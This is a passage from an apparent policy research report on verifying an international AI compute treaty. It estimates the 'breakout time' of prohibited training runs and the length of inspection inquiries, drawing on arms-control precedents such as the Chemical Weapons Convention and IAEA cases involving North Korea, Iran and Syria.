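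A single figure also hides the assumptions behind it. In a Brookings article, a defender of the one-year estimate replies to a critic that Iran's centrifuges would keep performing about as well as they had for eight years. The defender argues that Iran had little reason to hold its machines back because it wanted to build up a large stock of uranium quickly. This is plausible, but it is a judgment about Iran's motives, and if it were wrong, breakout time would be shorter than a year. Breakout time also doesn't measure intent. Iran's fell sharply between 2019 and 2020 without any sign that its leaders had decided to build a bomb.

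Negotiators used the number anyway because a target of one year let the two sides trade one limit against another. If Iran wanted to keep more uranium, for instance, it would have to run fewer centrifuges. A State Department official told the Congressional Research Service that breakout was "a useful metric to help quantify" American goals and a framework for negotiating limits on enrichment. The negotiators dealt with secret sites separately, through long-term surveillance of uranium mines, mills and centrifuge production.

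This seems a fair defense of the number as a bargaining tool, but it is a weaker defense of using the number as a forecast, as politicians and journalists often have.

### A breakout estimate for a training run

Anyone who makes a similar estimate for an AI cluster should state its end point. In the earlier example, the chips pass the treaty limit within a day but need 100 days to finish the model. Either period could be called the "breakout time", so a government could choose the shorter one to sound alarmed or the longer one to sound relaxed.

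The estimate should also specify whether it covers only the flagged cluster or every chip that the accused state could connect to it during the inquiry. If the state can double the number of chips working on the run, and they work together as efficiently as before, the remaining run time halves. An estimate for the flagged cluster should include a note that it excludes undeclared chips.

Finally, the estimate needs an error range, because a modest error can change whether the treaty works. In February 2020, the Institute for Science and International Security estimated breakout time at 3.8 months, with a range of 3.1 to 4.6. If the 90 days of remaining run time in the example are uncertain in the same proportion, the run could need from about 73 to 109 more days. The inquiry and the response together take 75 days, so at the short end of the range the model would be complete about two days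 before the chips stopped.

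## How long a prohibited training run takes

A rough breakout estimate for a training run needs four numbers:

run time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP per second per chip × share of peak achieved)

The chips' *utilization* is the share of their peak speed that they achieve. It stays well below 100 percent because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. An H100, the Nvidia chip that the MIRI draft uses as its unit of computing power, has a peak of about 10^15 FLOP per second. At 40 percent utilization, 100,000 H100s perform 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second, so a run of 10^24 FLOP takes 25,000 seconds, or about seven hours.

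| Cluster | 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 5 years | 500 years | 5,000 years |
| 100,000 H100s | 7 hours | 29 days | 289 days |
| Colossus 2 (equal to 1,475,000 H100s) | 28 minutes | 2 days | 20 days |

The MIRI draft limits unmonitored clusters to 16 H100s. Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, is the largest AI data center by computing power, according to late-2026 figures from the research group Epoch AI.

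The 100,000-chip cluster in our example would have been the largest in the world in September 2024. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the largest cluster has doubled about every seven months since then, so the times in the last row of the table should keep shrinking. Meta's Hyperion data center should have the computing power of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, enough to perform 10^27 FLOP in about eight days.

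The times for Colossus 2 are close to the minimum. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* notes that a single training run does not necessarily use a whole data center. If half the chips were answering users' questions, 10^27 FLOP would take 39 days instead of 20. Spreading a single run over more than a million chips may also lower utilization.

Utilization and number format can change the training time considerably. The table gives five years for 16 H100s to reach 10^24 FLOP, but Scher and colleagues calculate two, because they assume 50 percent utilization and a less precise number format that the chip processes about twice as fast. Their draft counts operations in the format used if that gives the higher total, so a developer cannot lower the count by switching to less precise numbers, although the run would finish sooner.

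Runs take longer at lower utilization. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15 to 35 percent utilization for the main stage of training on H800s, a related Nvidia chip with slower connections. At 15 percent, the 29 days in the table become 77. Inspectors who know only how many chips a cluster has could therefore misjudge the length of a run by a factor of two or more. With hardware that counts operations, they could measure the cluster's actual speed.

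### How long developers train

Epoch AI has published the lengths of more than a hundred training runs conducted since 2010. The next table lists some of the largest language models of their time. The last column applies the formula to Colossus 2, assuming the run uses every chip at 40 percent utilization.

| Model | Published | Total FLOP | Actual length | Same FLOP on Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
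| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 15 days | 9 minutes |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 64 days | 1.2 hours |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 95 days | 10 hours |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 100 days | 24 hours |
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 89 days | 18 hours |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 90 days | 7 days |

From GPT-4 to Grok 3, training computation grew about seventeenfold, but the length of the run barely changed because developers used more and faster chips to train the larger models. A three-month run is therefore a commercial convention, and the same models would take far less time to train on today's largest cluster.

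Epoch AI examined 38 language models that were each among the five largest when they came out, and estimates that their training time has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. In the table, most of that growth comes before 2023.

Our example is realistic. At 40 percent utilization, 100,000 H100s running for 100 days perform about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, the same as Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train Grok 3.

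There may be a point beyond which a longer run is not worthwhile. Suppose a developer must finish by a fixed date. If it starts later, it has less time to train but can use better algorithms and chips. If these improve together at a continuous rate *g* per year, the developer gets the most from its money with a run that lasts 1/*g* years. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and that the computing power a dollar buys grows 1.35 times a year:

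*g* = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.40, so 1/*g* ≈ 0.715 years, or 8.6 months

Epoch AI gives a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months and expects frontier runs to reach the limit around May 2027, or possibly as late as September 2029.

However, developers don't seem to plan this way. In 95 past training runs with enough data to check, the chips were on average about two and a half years old, so developers were often not using the best hardware they could buy. If they had been trading run length against chip quality, longer runs should have used less cost-effective chips, but there is no such pattern in the data. Some people who train models say progress in chips and algorithms is too unpredictable to plan around. The calculation also doesn't account for the fact that a developer can still use its chips after the run ends.

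Nine months could still be roughly right as an upper limit, because only two of the runs on Epoch AI's list lasted longer than 180 days. OpenAI Five took 296 days and DreamerV3 took 272. Both learned to play games and used far less computation than a modern language model.

A government breaking a treaty would have different incentives from a commercial developer. If the treaty had largely halted progress in algorithms and chips, the government would gain little by waiting for better ones, so the argument for a nine-month limit would no longer apply. But each extra week of training would give inspectors another chance to catch it, so it would probably want the shortest run its chips allow. Inspectors therefore shouldn't count on having the three months that commercial developers usually take.

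### What changes the remaining run time

When an alarm sounds, what matters is the work the run still has to do:

remaining run time = (planned total FLOP − FLOP already done) ÷ actual FLOP per second

Monitoring hardware may be able to supply the last two numbers. The planned total is harder to learn because only the developer knows when it intends to stop. In our example, the cluster has performed about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP by the alarm on day 10, which is already 35 times the treaty limit. The accused state needs another 19 days if it plans to stop at 10^26 FLOP, another 90 if it plans a model on the scale of Grok 3, and about another 279 if it plans to reach 10^27 FLOP. Inspectors could see the same activity on day 10 in all three cases.

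The MIRI draft partly solves this problem for lawful runs by requiring the state to submit its code, its data and an estimate of the total compute before any run above 10^22 FLOP starts. Inspectors have no estimate for a secret run, so after an alarm they would have to rely on what the accused state told them or on evidence such as the amount of training data. The state could also stop earlier than planned and use a checkpoint, a copy of the model that developers save during training so that they can resume an interrupted run. Checkpoints are usable models, though usually weaker than the finished one.

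#### Starting from an existing model

A state may not have to train a model from scratch, because it can train an existing one further. Similarly, a country with uranium enriched to 20 percent has already done most of the enrichment work needed to reach weapon grade. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, many of which are probably available for anyone to download. They consider it impossible to stop people from using such models, so their draft agreement limits further training of models that predate it to 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the limit for new models. At 40 percent utilization, the 100,000 H100s would reach that limit in about 42 minutes.

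Developers now train models to reason through problems after an expensive first stage in which the models learn from a huge body of text. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that for a time this later stage produced gains comparable to those from larger first-stage runs, with a tiny fraction of the computation. A state with a strong base model might therefore need only the later stage.

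This work is slower per operation, which offsets some of the saving. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from the results. The chips spend much of their time generating these attempts, which uses them less efficiently. Denain and Wu assume 5 to 20 percent utilization for reinforcement learning, and as low as 1 percent in their appendix. At 10 percent, 10^24 FLOP would take the 100,000 H100s 28 hours instead of seven. Even so, a run that needs a hundredth of the computation and takes four times as long per operation finishes in a twenty-fifth of the time.

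All of these estimates concern the flagged cluster, and they become less certain if the accused state may have undeclared or scattered hardware elsewhere.

#### Better algorithms

Estimates of how fast better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability vary widely. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, puts the rate at about 1.6 times a year if the data and model size stay the same. Scher and colleagues use a factor of three. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of ten, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest of these estimates, which would mean the computation needed halves every two months.

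The next table applies each rate to a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today, or 29 days on 100,000 H100s.

| Yearly fall in FLOP needed | Estimate from | Run time after one year | Run time after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | Gundlach | 18 days | 11 days |
| 3 times | Scher and colleagues | 10 days | 3 days |
| 10 times | Epoch AI | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 60 times | MIRI | 12 hours | 12 minutes |

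The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Gundlach's figure leaves out improvements in training data, which probably account for most of the progress, according to the Epoch AI post. MIRI's figure tracks the model that reaches each level of ability with the least computation, so it covers developers that catch up with what others have already achieved, perhaps by learning from their models.

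In *distillation*, developers train a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the original model's abilities with about 3 percent of the computation. Shortcuts like this might help a state reproduce an existing dangerous model, but they would probably help less if it wanted to build something better than any existing model.

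No single figure here is reliable enough to use alone. The Epoch AI post calls the evidence "pretty shoddy", because developers rarely publish how much computation they used and models can do well on tests without being equally useful elsewhere. It also discusses evidence that some improvements save much more computation in large runs than in small ones. If so, small clusters would save less than the averages suggest, which would make it safer for a treaty to leave them unmonitored.

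The choice of rate also affects Epoch AI's nine-month limit, which assumes a rate of three times a year. The same formula gives about 16 months at 1.6 times a year and less than three months at 60 times a year.

Better algorithms mostly shorten the next run, since a developer has already chosen its method for the current one. A treaty could also slow algorithmic progress. Under the MIRI draft, runs above 10^22 FLOP may use only approved techniques, and the draft's definition of training methods includes ways of selecting and generating data. If these restrictions worked, today's run times might remain a fair guide for some years. Otherwise, inspectors would have to keep revising their estimates, perhaps several times a year at the faster rates of progress.

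### When breakout is complete

Most of the estimates so far measure breakout as the time until the model is finished. Other end points give very different times, as they do in the nuclear case.

| End point | Time from the start in the example |
|---|---|
| The run crosses the FLOP limit | 7 hours |
| The model is finished | 100 days |
| A model has a dangerous ability | Unknown: days, months or years |
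| One state has a decisive lead | Probably months or years |

Crossing the FLOP limit is the easiest end point to define. Inspectors would not have to prove intent, because the MIRI draft assumes that anyone who exceeds its limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. But nobody could complete an inquiry in seven hours, let alone the 28 minutes that Colossus 2 would need. There is also little reason to try, since models above the limit already exist, and Scher and colleagues set it below the level at which they expect models to be dangerous with current algorithms. Crossing the limit therefore works better as a reason to open an inquiry than as a deadline for finishing one.

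A dangerous ability, such as helping to build a biological weapon or automating AI research, is closer to what the treaty is meant to prevent, but nobody knows how much computation it takes. If it appears at 10^25 FLOP, the 100,000 H100s would reach it in three days. If it appears at 10^28 FLOP, they would need almost eight years, and Colossus 2 would need a little over six months. The ability might appear partway through a run, and inspectors might learn of it only by testing a checkpoint. The MIRI draft would let its technical body request checkpoints of approved runs and order a pause if a model showed worrying abilities, but a state training in secret would be unlikely to offer them.

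Whether a lead is decisive depends on what rivals can do as well as on the model. Scher and colleagues similarly define breakout as an attempt to create superintelligence before anyone else can stop it. *Agreements Have a Clock* uses an AI Futures Project scenario in which AI, developed at full speed, takes 18 months to go from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. A country might gain a decisive advantage well before the end of that period, and the paper acknowledges that its definition of a decisive breakout is an assumption. The time could also shrink while everyone complies. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that the computing power countries would accumulate during Plan A's pause would greatly speed up any rapid, self-reinforcing improvement in AI if the deal collapsed.

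The finished model seems the most practical end point for setting an inquiry's deadline. Inspectors can estimate when it will arrive, and stopping the run before then is still useful. However, a dangerous ability could appear earlier, so this end point isn't always safe. Cautious treaty drafters could add a margin by basing the deadline on a smaller model than the one the accused state appears to be training. If they chose 10^26 FLOP as the smallest total that worried them, the breakout time in the example would be 29 days instead of 100.

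### The work before the final run

Before a model's final training run, developers test ideas in smaller runs, generate training data and train models that they never release. Denain and Wu estimate how much of three companies' spending on research computing went to the final runs of released models.

| Company | Period of spending | Research computing | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
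| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. The share of MiniMax's spending that went to final runs is uncertain because a single video model accounts for about 40 percent of its estimated spending on those runs. Without its video models, the share would fall to about 12 percent.

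By these figures, total spending is four to ten times the cost of the final runs. If the whole effort in our example took proportionally longer on the same 100,000 chips, 100 days would become about 1.2 to 2.8 years. This conversion is crude because the shares measure money rather than FLOP, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do. A company's research budget also pays for work on future products, which a state trying to finish quickly could skip.

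A state that starts behind may need less research because others have already shown what works. Denain and Wu note that it can read published papers, study finished models or train on their outputs. They therefore expected the two smaller companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, to spend a larger share on final runs than OpenAI. MiniMax did, but Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to support a conclusion.

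The length of the final run can therefore understate the time a state needs after deciding to build a prohibited model. Those earlier experiments could also give inspectors more time, if monitoring detects them. But treaty drafters who followed the IAEA's approach would assume a well-prepared violator, which would be nearly accurate for the United States and China. Their companies have already done years of this research and would still know the results under a treaty, so either country might have only the final run left to do. A country without such companies might need years of experiments first.

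## The steps and deadlines of an inquiry into an alarm

The running example allows 60 days for the inquiry. The actual time would depend on what inspectors have to establish and how much the accused state helps them. In the example, they would have to test the state's claims that the device is faulty and that the chips were only doing inference.

Under the MIRI draft, a state with a concern notifies the accused state, which must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and explain itself within 5 days. If the explanation doesn't settle the matter, the concerned state can ask the Executive Council for a *challenge inspection*, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The council must approve the visit by consensus, and the accused state must then open the site within 24 hours. No country has to accept more than 20 of these inspections a year.

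Scher and colleagues call this timeline aggressive. They hope it is fast enough that states will wait for a ruling before acting on their own, which under the draft could mean a cyberattack or a military strike on the hardware. But the draft sets deadlines for only a few of the steps an inquiry would need and gives no duration for most of the others, so estimates for those have to come from other treaties or from guesswork.

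### Testing the state's claims

Inspectors would probably start with the monitoring device, because the case may end if it is broken. They need its calibration records and a way to test it in place. For example, they could run a small training job of known size on a few chips and see whether the device reports it correctly. The test should show whether the device works, has failed or has been tampered with. The accused state can stall by objecting to the test or to the people conducting it. The draft doesn't say how long this step would take.

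Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, a 1996 ban on all nuclear explosions that has never entered into force, members would approve a list of inspection equipment in advance, and the treaty's staff would certify and seal each item. The *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* lets the inspected state check the equipment when inspectors arrive and reject anything uncertified, but still requires it to get the inspectors to the site within 36 hours. An AI treaty could settle in advance how to test a monitor, which might keep a complaint about the device from delaying the rest of the inquiry.

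Inspectors also need to preserve the logs, which include the device's own records, the data center's list of jobs, and readings of power use and network traffic. Inspectors would copy each file and compute its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the contents, so that both sides can argue from the same evidence. Copying might take only hours, although the draft has no figure for this either. The larger danger is that the logs disappear before inspectors copy them, because the system overwrites old records or the operator deletes them. It would be safest if the monitoring system continuously stored copies outside the operator's control.

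Existing rules for preserving evidence mostly concern physical objects. For challenge inspections, the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* (Federation of American Scientists) requires the accused state to start recording vehicles leaving the site no later than 12 hours after inspectors arrive in the country. The MIRI draft similarly lets officials inspect people and vehicles leaving during the 24 hours before access. These checks might catch someone removing chips, but they would not catch an operator deleting logs inside the building.

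The next step is to ask the accused state for an explanation. The draft allows 5 days for this, half the 10 days in the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, and Scher and colleagues think even 5 may be too long. The period apparently starts with the notice, but the draft doesn't specify how soon after an alarm a state must send one. It also sets no deadline for a second answer if the first is vague, so an accused state that answers promptly but incompletely could stretch this step to weeks. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the accuser can ask for further clarification, and the convention's council can have a group of experts examine the evidence. If the doubt remains after 60 days, the accuser can request a special session of all the members.

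#### Re-running the declared work

If the accused state says its chips were only doing inference, inspectors can re-run a sample of that work on computers they trust and check whether the outputs match. For each job, they need the model, the inputs, the software settings and the recorded outputs. The MIRI draft lists such re-runs among its verification methods. The operator declares what the chips have been doing, and the treaty's technical body coordinates re-runs to check the declarations.

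A match shows that the declared job could have produced those outputs, but the chips may also have done other work, so inspectors must check whether the declared work accounts for all the computation. If re-runs indicate that the declared inference needed only a tenth of the FLOP that the device counted, the state has to explain the rest or show that the count is wrong.

Inspectors don't need to repeat everything. If a share *f* of the records is false and they re-run *n* records chosen at random, then

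chance of finding at least one false record = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If half the records are false, inspectors who sample five have a 97 percent chance of finding at least one false record. If only 1 percent are false, they need about 300 samples for a 95 percent chance. A violator might well try to hide a run this small, because 1 percent of the cluster is 1,000 H100s, which could reach the treaty limit of 10^24 FLOP in 29 days at 40 percent utilization.

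The computing would be quick. If each sample covered one hour of work by one chip, 16 similar chips could repeat 300 samples in less than a day. Getting the material could take far longer, since the accused state may refuse to hand over a company's model or its users' private messages. The draft partly addresses this problem for training runs that need approval by having the technical body's staff review code and data under supervision, on site if necessary. The same arrangement might work for re-runs.

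Inspectors and the accused state could also disagree about what counts as a match. Different kinds of chips round numbers slightly differently, so a re-run may not exactly reproduce even an honest state's results. The treaty would need to set an agreed tolerance. Otherwise, the state could dismiss every mismatch as a rounding error. The draft does not estimate how long re-runs would take.

### Visiting the site and examining the equipment

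A challenge inspection requires the council's approval and a team that both the accuser and the accused accept. The inspectors report independently on how many chips there are, how cables connect them and what they are running. The draft suggests that inspectors should be able to get from an international airport to any monitored cluster within 12 hours. It does not limit how long the council may take to approve the visit or how long the visit may last. The accused state could also stall by rejecting inspectors, although the technical body is supposed to keep lists of inspectors both sides have already approved.

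In the running example, inspectors may not need a challenge inspection. The flagged cluster already has monitoring hardware under the treaty, and the draft obliges states to accept continuous on-site verification at such facilities, which can include resident inspectors. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, a June 2026 post by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University, describes a precedent. Under a 1987 missile treaty, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. They could not enter the factory, but inspectors at a data center would need to see the machines. The MIRI draft also allows foreign inspectors less physical access at facilities that are sensitive for national security, and a government might choose such a facility for a prohibited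 run.

An AI treaty would need its own rules for protecting secrets during a visit. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the inspected state may cover sensitive equipment, log off computers and turn off data displays, as long as these have nothing to do with chemical weapons. In a data center, inspectors would need to examine the computers themselves. One alternative would be a fixed set of tests that show only whether the cluster passed, but states would have to agree on the tests beforehand.

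The inspectors may then have to take some equipment apart. They would look for cables that bypass the monitor, altered software inside the device, or chips missing from the treaty's register. This should show whether the hardware matches the declaration and whether anyone has tampered with it. The draft forbids inspectors of approved training runs from taking data or storage devices out of the facility. If the same rule applied to an inquiry, they would have to bring their own laboratory equipment and analyze these on site.

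Finding people who can do this work may be hard. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that inspectors at the IAEA and its chemical weapons counterpart earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. A shortage of experts would slow every inquiry, even when the accused state cooperates. The draft gives no duration for examining equipment.

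### The report and the ruling

The inspectors set out their findings in a technical report, which brings together the test results, logs, re-runs and observations from the site. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires a preliminary report within 72 hours of the inspectors' return. The accused state must receive a draft of the final report within 20 days of the inspection's end, and the final version is due within 30 days. The *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (Centre for International Law, 1996) gives the accused state 48 hours to comment on the draft and allows inspectors who disagree with each other to attach their differing observations. Both treaties let the accused state ask for the removal of information unrelated to the inspection. Such requests could delay an AI case, where much of the evidence would be confidential.

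The MIRI draft is less specific. The Executive Council may ask the technical body to compile documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend a solution, but the draft sets no deadline for any of these steps.

The council then decides whether there was a violation. If it finds one, it can order more monitoring, make the state give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend stronger action. It has no deadline for this decision either. Even if the accused state acknowledged the notice in 36 hours, explained itself in 5 days and opened the site in 24 hours, the council could still be deliberating when the run finished. This is a serious gap, because a government is more likely to wait for a ruling if it knows when the ruling will come.

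### Time limits in other treaties

The next table compares the draft's limits with those in two treaties and the 2015 Iran nuclear deal. "None" means there is no fixed limit. The Iran deal's procedure concerned only access to suspicious sites, so the last three rows don't apply to it.

| Step | MIRI draft | Chemical Weapons Convention | Test-ban treaty | 2015 Iran deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation from the accused state | 5 days | 10 days | 2 days | None |
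| Decision on an inspection or access | None | 12 hours to stop an inspection | 4 days | 21 days |
| Access to the site | 1 day after approval | 4.5 days after inspectors arrive | 9 days after the request | 24 days after the request |
| Length of the inspection | None | 3.5 days | 60 days, or 130 if extended | – |
| Final report | None | 30 days after the inspection | None | – |
| Ruling on a violation | None | None | None | – |

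The 24 days in the Iran deal had three parts, according to NIAC's *Verification Under the Iran Deal*, an explainer from an Iranian American advocacy group. Iran and the IAEA had 14 days to agree on access. If they failed, a Joint Commission of the deal's members had 7 days to decide, and Iran then had 3 days to comply. But as The Algemeiner's *Iran Could Stall IAEA Inspectors More Than 78 Days Under Nuclear Deal* pointed out, the IAEA first had to ask Iran for an explanation, and that stage had no time limit. Iran could have used that stage to question the intelligence behind the request.

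Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the accused state has up to 36 hours to bring inspectors to the site and another 72 to negotiate the perimeter, the boundary of the area to inspect. An AI treaty could avoid much of this negotiation by fixing the boundary of each data center when the owner declares it. The Convention also allows the 84-hour inspection to be extended with the accused state's agreement, which an innocent state might give to clear its name.

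The test-ban treaty allows much more time on site because inspectors may have to search a large area and drill for evidence of an underground explosion. They must send a progress report within 25 days of the inspection's approval, and the search continues unless a majority of the treaty's council votes to stop it. A data center is closer in size to a chemical plant than to a large search area, so the convention's 84-hour limit seems the better guide for the visit, though not for the laboratory work that might follow.

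Neither treaty sets a deadline for the ruling. The council of the Chemical Weapons Convention must review the final report as soon as it arrives, but it has no set date for reaching a conclusion. Drafters may find it easier to set deadlines for letting inspectors in or sending a document than for making a political judgment. States have also let some nuclear disputes run for years, so an inquiry could take longer than the limits in the table suggest.

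### A fast path and a slow path

A rough estimate of the inquiry's total length requires assumptions as well as these limits. In the fastest path below, the accused state cooperates fully and the experts are ready. In the slow path, the state uses most of the time it can get but never refuses outright, and no council member blocks a decision.

| Step | Fastest path | Slow path | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
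| Check the device | 1 day | 7 days | Assumption |
| Preserve the logs | Same day | 3 days | Assumption |
| Get an explanation | 2 days | 10 days | Fast: assumption. Slow: the draft's limit, twice |
| Re-run samples | 1 day | 14 days | Assumption |
| Approve the inspection | 1 day | 21 days | Fast: assumption. Slow: Iran deal |
| Get access | 1 day | 1 day | MIRI draft |
| Visit the site | 2 days | 4 days | Fast: assumption. Slow: Chemical Weapons Convention |
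| Examine equipment | 2 days | 30 days | Assumption |
| Write the report | 3 days | 30 days | Chemical Weapons Convention |
| Rule | 1 day | 14 days | Assumption |
| Total | 14 days | 134 days | |

The 60 days in the running example fall between the two totals. Neither total is a reliable forecast, because 10 of the 14 days in the fast path and 68 of the 134 in the slow path are assumptions. If the visit lasted as long as the test-ban treaty permits, the slow path would take 260 days.

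Inspectors could save time by working on several steps at once. If operators have already declared their workloads, re-runs can begin before the accused state gives its explanation. If inspectors checked the device, copied the logs and re-ran samples while waiting for that explanation and the council's approval, the slow path would take 110 days instead of 134.

### How an accused state can block the inspection

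Both totals assume that the council approves the inspection, but it may not. The Executive Council would start with two members, the United States and China, and a proposal fails if either objects. If the United States requested an inspection of a Chinese cluster after an alarm, China could vote against it, and the 24-hour limit for access would never start. The United States could do the same for its own clusters. Countries without a seat have no such vote, so the 24-hour rule would be strictest for the countries least able to train a frontier model.

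The accused member could probably block the ruling too. The draft requires consensus for all "proactive" council decisions. It doesn't define "proactive", but a finding that a member has broken the treaty would presumably count.

Without the veto, both countries might refuse to join the treaty, because each could then send inspectors into the other's data centers. The draft also gives the accuser other evidence, since the technical body must pass all its monitoring data to both governments and each government runs its own verification effort. A separate rule requires operators to power off hardware whose use the technical body cannot verify. Still, a government whose request failed would have to judge the evidence alone and decide whether to act on it. Scher and colleagues wanted fast rulings so that governments would not have to make that choice.

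Other agreements make an inspection harder to block:

- Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote to stop it within 12 hours. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the vote.
- Under the test-ban treaty, an inspection needs at least 30 votes in favor. The accused state may speak but not vote.
- Under the Iran deal, Iran, China and Russia could not have blocked a decision on access without the support of a Western member, according to the Wisconsin Project's *How Will Inspections Work in Iran under the Nuclear Deal?*

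If a council of two adopted the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule that neither the accuser nor the accused can vote, no one could vote to stop an inspection, so every request by one member against the other would go ahead. The annual limit of 20 would then be the main protection against harassment.

### Automatic triggers

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that an unusual pattern of computation should automatically trigger a challenge inspection, without an accusation. They studied 99 verification and compliance mechanisms from 33 arms control treaties between 1959 and 2015, and recommend a new international inspectorate for AI. It would monitor electricity grids, chip exports, patterns in cloud computing and data that companies chose to share.

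They want automatic triggers because states have historically not requested challenge inspections when a great power backed the suspected violator. A small country might not want to accuse an ally of China or the United States, even with good evidence. If a measurement triggers the inspection, no government has to make the accusation.

The MIRI draft already lets the council consider an inspection without an accusation, based on the technical body's own analysis, but the council still has to approve the inspection by consensus. To solve the problem in the running example, a trigger would have to replace the council's approval as well as the accusation. The Alva Myrdal Centre post does not discuss this veto, and the two governments that hold it would have to agree to give it up.

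With automatic triggers, each false alarm would also lead to an inspection. If a country had 200 monitored clusters and each produced a false alarm once every five years, it would face 40 inspections a year, twice the limit in the MIRI draft. Data on electricity and chip exports would probably produce more false alarms than a monitor inside the data center, because they reveal less about what the chips are doing. Under the test-ban treaty, the council can make a state that files a frivolous request pay for the preparations, or suspend its right to make requests. Such penalties wouldn't prevent false alarms from faulty sensors. Andersson Sundén and colleagues list calibrating the triggers as remaining work.

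As a compromise, an alarm could automatically trigger only the early steps. Inspectors would test the device, copy the logs and re-run samples after every alarm, and visit the site only if those checks did not settle the matter. They might then resolve most false alarms within a few days, without using any of the year's inspections.

Under an automatic rule, a state could still refuse to let the inspectors in, but the refusal would break the treaty, and other governments would know about it within a day or so. Under the MIRI draft, a council member can keep inspectors out by voting no, without breaking the treaty.

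## How long past arms control inquiries took

The 14-day and 134-day estimates are based on written deadlines and assumptions. Real inquiries into nuclear violations have taken much longer. The table covers four, from the first credible sign of a violation to the day the IAEA's Board of Governors found that the state was not complying with its safeguards agreement.

| Case | First credible sign | Main evidence in hand | Formal finding | Total time | Time after the evidence |
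|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | July 1992 | November 1992 | April 1, 1993 | 9 months | 4 months |
| Iran, first case | August 2002 | End of 2003 | September 24, 2005 | 3 years 1 month | 1 year 9 months |
| Syria | September 2007 | End of 2008 | June 9, 2011 | 3 years 9 months | 2 years 5 months |
| Iran, undeclared locations | 2018 | January 2021 | June 12, 2025 | About 7 years | 4 years 5 months |

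The starting dates and the evidence dates both involve some judgment. The evidence dates mark roughly when inspectors had most of the facts that pointed to a violation. Syria's case could instead start in June 2008, when the IAEA's director general told the board about the suspected reactor, which would make it three years long. Even the shortest of the four inquiries took about twice as long as the slow path.

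### Why North Korea's case was quick

North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992. The next month it declared its nuclear material, including a small amount of plutonium that it said it had separated from spent fuel in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors sampled both the plutonium and the waste. Their isotopes should have been consistent if both came from the same operation, but the IAEA (1993) told the UN Security Council that they were like "two gloves which don't match". The analysis suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium several times and had not declared all of it, but inspectors could not tell from it whether the missing amount was grams or kilograms.

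The discrepancies began to emerge in July 1992, about two months after inspections started, according to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993). In September, North Korea let officials briefly visit two sites. One was unrelated to nuclear work. The other appeared to be a one-story building with military equipment inside, but satellite pictures taken during its construction showed a lower floor that landscaping had since hidden. Pictures of another suspected waste site showed it being covered with earth, trees and shrubs. Separating a kilogram of plutonium leaves about 200 cubic meters of waste, which is much harder to hide than the plutonium itself.

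North Korea and the agency argued over access for most of the next two months. North Korea said the sites were military and objected that the agency had used information from another country. On February 9, 1993, the agency formally requested a *special inspection*, which can cover places and information that routine inspections can't. The board backed the request on February 25 and asked for a new report within a month. On March 12, North Korea announced it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and four days later it refused to receive inspectors. The board ruled on April 1, 51 days after the formal request.

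The inquiry moved this quickly largely because the evidence was strong. Inspectors had taken the samples themselves and compared the results with North Korea's declaration, so board members could see the contradiction without relying on another country's intelligence. The satellite images, viewed by the board in a closed session, suggested where the missing waste might be. The board adopted its resolutions of February 25 and March 18 without a vote, and each time set a date for the next report.

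The board also kept its ruling narrow. It found that North Korea was breaking its agreement by refusing access, and that the IAEA could not verify that the country had diverted no plutonium to weapons. It did not decide whether diversion had occurred. Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, explains that the negotiators of the model agreement expected diversion to be hard to prove and wanted the board to be able to act without proof. The ruling was quick, but about ten years later the IAEA still could not verify North Korea's 1992 declaration.

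### Where the time went in Iran and Syria

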